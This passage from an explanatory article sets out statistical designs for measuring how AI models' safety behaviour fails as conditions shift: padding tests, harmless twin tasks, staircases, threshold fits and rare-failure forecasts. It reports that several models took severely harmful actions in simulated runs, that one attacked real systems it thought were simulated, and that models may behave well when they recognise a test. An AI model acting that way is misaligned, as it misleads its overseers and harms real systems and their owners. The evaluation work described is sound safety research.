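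The simulated version controls the conditions better and allows comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. In every such run, the model first stated that its environment was simulated, which was true this time.

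## Test designs that can tell the two patterns apart

The incidents of 2026 happened under uncontrolled conditions, so nobody can place them on a failure curve. A designed test varies one condition in measured steps and keeps the others constant. For example, to find out whether an office agent still refuses harmful tasks as its context grows, a developer can add harmless background text before each task and test the agent at several lengths.

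### Choosing the levels and the tasks

A logarithmic scale suits context length if users supply anything from a one-page letter to a whole archive. Levels of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens cover that range, each roughly three times the last. A condition with no added text can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, but it provides a baseline. The developer should fix these levels before seeing any results, because choosing afterwards which points to include could create or remove a jump.

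All other conditions should stay the same. The type and position of padding also affect how well agents perform, so a test that switched from fiction to encyclopedia articles halfway up the scale would measure two shifts at once. In their padding tests, Hadeliya and colleagues used one provider for GPT-4.1-nano and another for their other three models, and they couldn't rule out that the providers' safety filters had affected the results. To find out what customers will experience, the developer should test the same combination of model, filters and settings that customers use.

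Each harmful task also needs a harmless twin of similar length and difficulty. For example, the agent might be asked to send a payslip to the employee it belongs to, which is harmless, or to a stranger, which it should refuse. If the agent starts refusing both requests as the context grows, it is over-refusing. If it can no longer find the payslip, it has lost ability. The safety behaviour alone has failed only if the agent keeps helping the employee and starts helping the stranger too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests both sides of such pairs, using ones that lie near the boundary of refusal and were absent from training, instead of treating a whole topic as unsafe.

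The test should use the same pairs at every length. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to compare models with 90% fewer questions by choosing the questions that are most informative about each model's ability. This saves money when conditions are constant. But if the agent receives blatant requests at 10,000 tokens and borderline ones at 30,000, its failure rate may rise even if length has no effect. Correcting for each question's usual difficulty may not solve this, because the shift can change which questions are hard.

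### Scoring and repeating

For each run, testers should separately record whether the model failed, how severe the failure was, and how confident the model or its monitor was. A combined score can hide a change in any one of these. For agents, they should also record whether the first alarm came before or after the harmful action.

Tests should sample several answers per prompt, because a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it another time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers per prompt from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

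Part of this variation comes from sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, 5% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0 and 24% did at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. The share of Llama's prompts that changed label across all 20 answers also depended on the judge, at 32% with one and 27% with another.

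The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain topics. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% received their most common label fewer than 16 times out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A test set with many copyright requests will therefore need more repeats than one about self-harm.

Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when the test combines several temperatures. These numbers make it likely that a small sample leads to the same verdict as a large one. That standard is too weak for severe harms, because a prompt that produces working weapon instructions once in ten answers still has "refusal" as its most common label.

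Repeats are expensive when each run is a long agent task. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, reduce the cost by choosing which prompt to repeat next. They treat each prompt's failure probability as unknown and update a probability distribution for it after every run. If all values are equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ runs with $r$ failures the distribution is

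$$\text{Beta}(1 + r,\; 1 + n - r).$$

After ten runs of a prompt without a failure, there is still a 31% chance that its failure probability exceeds 10%. After 30 such runs, the chance is about 4%. The method assigns each new run to the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts have a failure probability above a chosen limit.

On two agent benchmarks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than spreading them evenly. It saved few runs on 100 harmful prompts given to GPT-4o mini, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way. It will probably save the most runs in the middle of a transition, where some prompts have flipped and others haven't.

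With a fixed number of runs, repeating prompts also means testing fewer of them. Suppose half of all possible prompts always fail at some shift size and the other half never do. If testers run 500 prompts once each, the average failure rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If they run 50 prompts ten times each, the standard error is about 7 points. The second plan estimates the average less precisely, but only it shows that each prompt gives the same result every time.

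### Separating model A from model B

Models A and B, the invented examples with a gradual and a steep failure curve, both fail 4.7% of the time at a shift size of 3, so no number of trials there can tell them apart. At a shift of 4, A fails 12% of the time and B 95%, so ten trials will typically produce about one failure from A and nine or ten from B. If testers treat five or more failures as the sign of a model like B, they will misclassify A about 0.4% of the time and B almost never.

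Testing at whole-number shifts also puts an upper limit on B's transition width. B's failure rate is below 10% at a shift of 3 and above 90% at 4, so if the rate never falls as the shift increases, the transition spans less than one unit.

But the grid can't show the shape of the curve between those points. A model that jumped from 5% to 95% at exactly 3.5 would produce the same results as B. Tests at 3.25 and 3.75 can tell them apart, because B fails 18% and 82% of the time there, and the other model 5% and 95%. In 50 trials at 3.25, B should fail about nine times and the other model two or three times.

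Grok 4 Fast's collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens is ambiguous in the same way. These were consecutive test lengths, so its scores could have dropped at a single point or declined steadily over the whole interval. Runs at 60,000, 70,000 and 85,000 tokens would help show which happened.

### Adaptive sampling

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long had to decide where to add test points. In a typical experiment, they ask people whether a disc looks larger than a reference disc, then plot the share of "larger" answers against the disc's size. This usually gives an S-shaped curve, and they want to know its midpoint and slope.

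The most thorough method fixes the levels in advance and tests each one many times. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017), an accurate curve may require more than 100 trials at each of at least five well-placed levels. Many of these trials add little information, because the answers at levels far from the midpoint are nearly all the same.

A staircase uses fewer trials by choosing each level of shift according to the model's previous answers. In the simplest staircase for a safety test, testers increase the shift by one step after each safe response and decrease it by one step after each failure. The level then hovers around the point where the model fails half the time.

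Other rules find other points on the curve. Suppose testers increase the shift only after $j$ safe responses in a row and decrease it after any failure. The level settles where the two moves are equally likely, which happens at a failure rate $p$ with

$$(1-p)^j = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $j = 2$, the failure rate at that point is 29%, and with $j = 7$ it is 9.4%, close to the 10% at which the transition begins. A second staircase with the opposite rule, which decreases the shift only after seven failures in a row, settles where the failure rate is near 90.6%. The difference in shift between this point and the $j = 7$ point is roughly the transition width.

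In simulations, however, Witton and colleagues found that stopping a staircase too early tends to place the threshold too high and makes the estimate unreliable. In a safety test, a threshold that is too high would make the model look safer than it is. Staircases are also designed for curves that only rise. In long contexts, some models became less safe and then partly recovered, and a staircase might stay near the first change and miss the second. Testers should therefore begin with a coarse fixed grid over the whole range.

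Some adaptive methods estimate the midpoint and slope together. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) compared one of these, QUEST+, with staircases and with fixed levels. QUEST+ updates its estimates after every trial and picks the next level to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. It used 64 trials per person, while the staircases used up to 150 and the fixed levels at least 180.

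In earlier studies, adaptive methods sometimes gave slopes that were too steep. In a safety test, this error would make a gradual failure look abrupt.

Methods of this kind also consider only a limited range of curves. In the experiment with discs, Paire and colleagues excluded three people because QUEST+'s estimate of their curve's spread had reached the top of its allowed range. The psi method, which works similarly, could choose from only 12 slopes in the simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*. If a curve contained a true jump, such a method could at best return the steepest slope on its list. It is safer to use adaptive sampling to find the transition, then measure its slope with fresh trials at fixed levels across it.

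Lapses of attention also distort human results. In a study of 350 schoolchildren, Witton and colleagues found that the children got 19% of very easy trials wrong. Language models don't get bored, but judging errors have a similar effect. QUEST+ allows for lapses with a rate $\lambda$ that is the same at every level:

$$P(s) = \lambda + (1 - 2\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, $\sigma$ the spread and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. As with an unreliable judge, a large $\lambda$ flattens the measured curve. Testers can estimate $\lambda$ by including responses that are obviously safe or obviously harmful and counting how often the judge gets them wrong.

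### Testing for a threshold

A curve can rise steadily or change direction at some point along the axis. To test for a threshold at a point $\tau$, researchers can fit a straight line and a line with a bend, or "knot", at $\tau$:

$$y = a + bs \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + bs + c\,\max(0,\, s - \tau).$$

The bent line always fits at least as well, because it has an extra parameter, $c$. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

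$$\text{AIC} = 2q - 2\ln L,$$

where $q$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability of the data under the best fit. Lower values are better. Subtracting the bent line's AIC from the straight line's gives

$$\Delta\text{AIC} = 2\ln\frac{L_{\text{bent}}}{L_{\text{straight}}} - 2.$$

A common requirement for preferring the bent line is $\Delta\text{AIC} > 2$, which means that the data are at least 7.4 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. If the relationship is truly straight and the researchers fixed the knot in advance, a large sample will still meet this requirement by chance about 4.6% of the time. Trying many knots and keeping the best one produces false thresholds more often.

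Fukui (2026) used this test in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, a study of simulated groups. Language models played ten people in a residential facility, under growing sexual and social pressure from an authority figure. Fukui varied the share of agents with an added safety prompt, which told them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. He measured collective pathology with an index based on keyword counts, which rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective speech. Giving more agents the safety prompt lowered the index in English but raised it in Japanese, a reversal he calls "alignment backfire".

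An early pilot with two runs at each of 11 levels suggested a threshold. Before the confirmatory stage of a larger study, Fukui registered a test that placed the knot at 50% and required a $\Delta\text{AIC}$ above 2. The full dataset covered 16 languages and 1,174 runs, with the safety prompt given to 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of agents. Neither index met the requirement, with a $\Delta\text{AIC}$ of 1.5 for the pathology index and −1.9 for a second index, which measured protective talk combined with private monologue.

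These two null results differ in strength. If the fits differ only in the extra parameter, a value of −1.9 means that the bend barely improved the fit. With a value of 1.5, the data are nearly six times as probable under the bent line, and chance would produce a result at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The data are therefore too weak to support Fukui's conclusion that every increase in the share of prompted agents has a proportional effect and that "there is no safe dose".

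The result is evidence against a large bend at 50% that most of the languages share. It doesn't rule out a jump at 85%, because the study tested no levels between 70% and 100%. A combined fit could also look straight if each language had its threshold at a different point, or if bends in opposite directions cancelled out. The study only illustrates the method, since it varied the share of agents with a safety prompt rather than the degree of distribution shift. Before running a test like this, researchers can simulate data with a known threshold and count how often their design detects it.

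Lines should be fitted to the log-odds of failure, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the raw failure rate. Model A fails gradually, but its failure rate rises from 1.8% at a shift of 2 to 12% at 4 and 50% at 6, so a bent line would fit the raw rates better than a straight one. On the log-odds scale, every logistic curve is a straight line, with a slope of 1 for A and 6 for B. The slope measures how abrupt the failure is, so B fails abruptly even though its line has no bend. A bend on this scale suggests that something else changed partway along the shift axis.

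### Reversing the shift

To test recovery, testers should go back through the same levels after reaching the largest shift. If 5% of runs fail at some level while the shift is increasing and 15% fail at that level while it is decreasing, the failure shows hysteresis. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 140 runs in each direction.

How to test whether safe behaviour returns depends on the kind of shift. If the weights are fixed, a new conversation with a short context will always restore the earlier behaviour, so testing this way is uninformative. Continuing a conversation in which the agent has already failed is more useful. Testers can remove the padding that lengthened the context, leave the agent's own messages and actions in place, and give it another harmful task. They should also compare the agent's files and accounts with a copy saved at the start,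 because damage may remain even if the agent behaves well again.

When fine-tuning caused the failure, reloading the old weights proves little for the same reason. Testers should try a repair that a customer would use, such as training on good examples, and then repeat the harmful training to see whether the repair lasts. The good and bad examples should be the same length, because a difference in length made one earlier repair look more durable than it was.

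### Failures too rare to observe

If a model's failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ such runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ at the same confidence level. Reaching a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, and if the model fails in one of them, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 10,000.

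The runs have to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 prompts with ten repeats each, and each prompt tends to give the same result every time, there are effectively only 30 observations, and the limit for new prompts is about 10%.

Even 30,000 runs are few compared with the number of requests a popular model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A prompt the model refuses in every test run may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each test prompt and use the highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

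The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Define $Q(n)$ so that one prompt in $n$ has an elicitation probability above $Q(n)$. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern in which $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. They estimate the power from the ten highest values in the test and extend the trend to larger $n$.

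In an invented example, $-\ln Q(n)$ halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability that one prompt in this number exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each would probably find no failure here. But the first two rows are enough to predict that some of the next 100,000 prompts will produce harmful answers more than a third of the time.

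To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of these to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is lower than the total probability of a harmful answer.

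Seventy-two percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words, and the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

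The forecasts can also cover many small risks that add up to a large one, although no single prompt is dangerous.

These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not the conditions, and they leave distribution shift to future work. At a shift of 2, model B fails about once in 8,000 trials, so a good forecast would predict about 12 failures in 100,000. It would not predict that B fails 95% of the time at a shift of 4, so testers would need a separate forecast for each shift size. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts while a model is in use to make them less vulnerable to changing conditions, which could track a gradual shift but not a sudden one.

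### Unknown training data and hidden directions

Outside testers rarely know what data a model was trained on, so they can't be sure how far a test condition is from the training data. A failure that looks new may have been in the safety data. One answer is to train a model on data that leave out certain known failures and then test it on those failures, as Feng and colleagues did for monitors with their MOOD benchmark.

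Leaving certain failures out of training works as a test only if they are absent from the training data. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of that data for the features that defined each test set. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. They also checked that the test sets couldn't be identified by simple features such as length. They concede that the underlying models' pre-training data probably included similar material, but argue that models learn most of their safety behaviour later.

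A developer could do the same for refusals by leaving one language or one kind of harm out of a model's safety training. To measure a failure curve, the developer would train several copies with different amounts of that material. But this is expensive, and the curve describes those copies, not the product customers use.

Experiments have shown that random sampling also misses rare but disastrous directions in a model's weights, and it misses rare prompts in the same way. If one prompt in a million triggers a severe failure, a random sample of 30,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of including one, while an attacker who searches for such prompts may find one quickly.

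Testers can also search for failures by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model to produce them. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss common ones because it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck. Testers should therefore plot search results and random samples as separate curves. At each shift size, the random sample estimates how often ordinary users will meet a failure, and the search shows how little effort an attacker needs to cause one.

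### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test than when it believes it is in real use. Feng and colleagues, citing Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, note that recent models increasingly mention in their reasoning that someone may be testing them. The simulated attacks of 2026 raised the same concern about GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

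A test will understate a model's failure rate if the model recognises the test and behaves well because it expects someone to be watching. The test may overstate the rate if the model attacks a system because it thinks the attack will have no real consequences, although Mythos 5 also attacked real systems that it wrongly believed were simulated.

A model's ability to recognise tests can also change the shape of a failure curve. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time at every context length, but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test. It recognises 90% of short tests, perhaps because they look artificial, and 10% of long ones. The measured failure rate then rises from 3.8% to 18.2% as the context grows, although the failure rate in real use stays at 20%.

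To check for this, testers can hold the shift constant and vary how realistic the task looks, as Anthropic and AISI did when they edited the records of earlier incidents. If the failure rate changes with realism, they need a separate curve for each level of realism. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested at each shift size, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. The best check is to compare the test results with closely monitored real use at the same shift size, though for severe harms that may be too dangerous.

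### Reading the results

No single observation is enough to show whether a failure is graceful or catastrophic. The table lists the main results such a test can produce and, for each, the rival explanation that testers would need to rule out next.

| Observation | What it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The continuous measure, the pass/fail rate and most individual prompts all jump between the same two levels. | Abrupt failure | Something else changed at that level, such as a provider's filter. |
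| The pass/fail rate jumps, but the continuous measure changes gradually. | A gradual change in the model that a cut-off or many compounding steps turn into a jump | The continuous measure doesn't track safety well. |
| The average and the individual prompts all change gradually. | Gradual failure | The judge's errors flattened the curves. |
| The average rises gradually, but individual prompts flip. | Abrupt failure for users with narrow needs | There were too few repeats to show a slope for each prompt. |
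| Harmful tasks succeed less often as the shift grows. | Safety that holds or improves | The agent has lost ability, which the harmless twins would reveal. |
| A bent line fits no better than a straight one. | No large bend at the tested point | The threshold lies elsewhere, or differs between prompts. |
| There are no failures in 300 runs. | A failure rate below about 1% in these conditions | The runs weren't independent, or the model recognised the test. |
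| Failures increase slowly and stay mild, alarms come first, and reversing the shift restores safety. | Graceful degradation | Random sampling missed a severe failure. |
| Severe failures appear within one step, without an alarm, and remain after the shift is reversed. | Catastrophic failure | The model believed that nothing real was at stake, or testers didn't fully undo the shift. |
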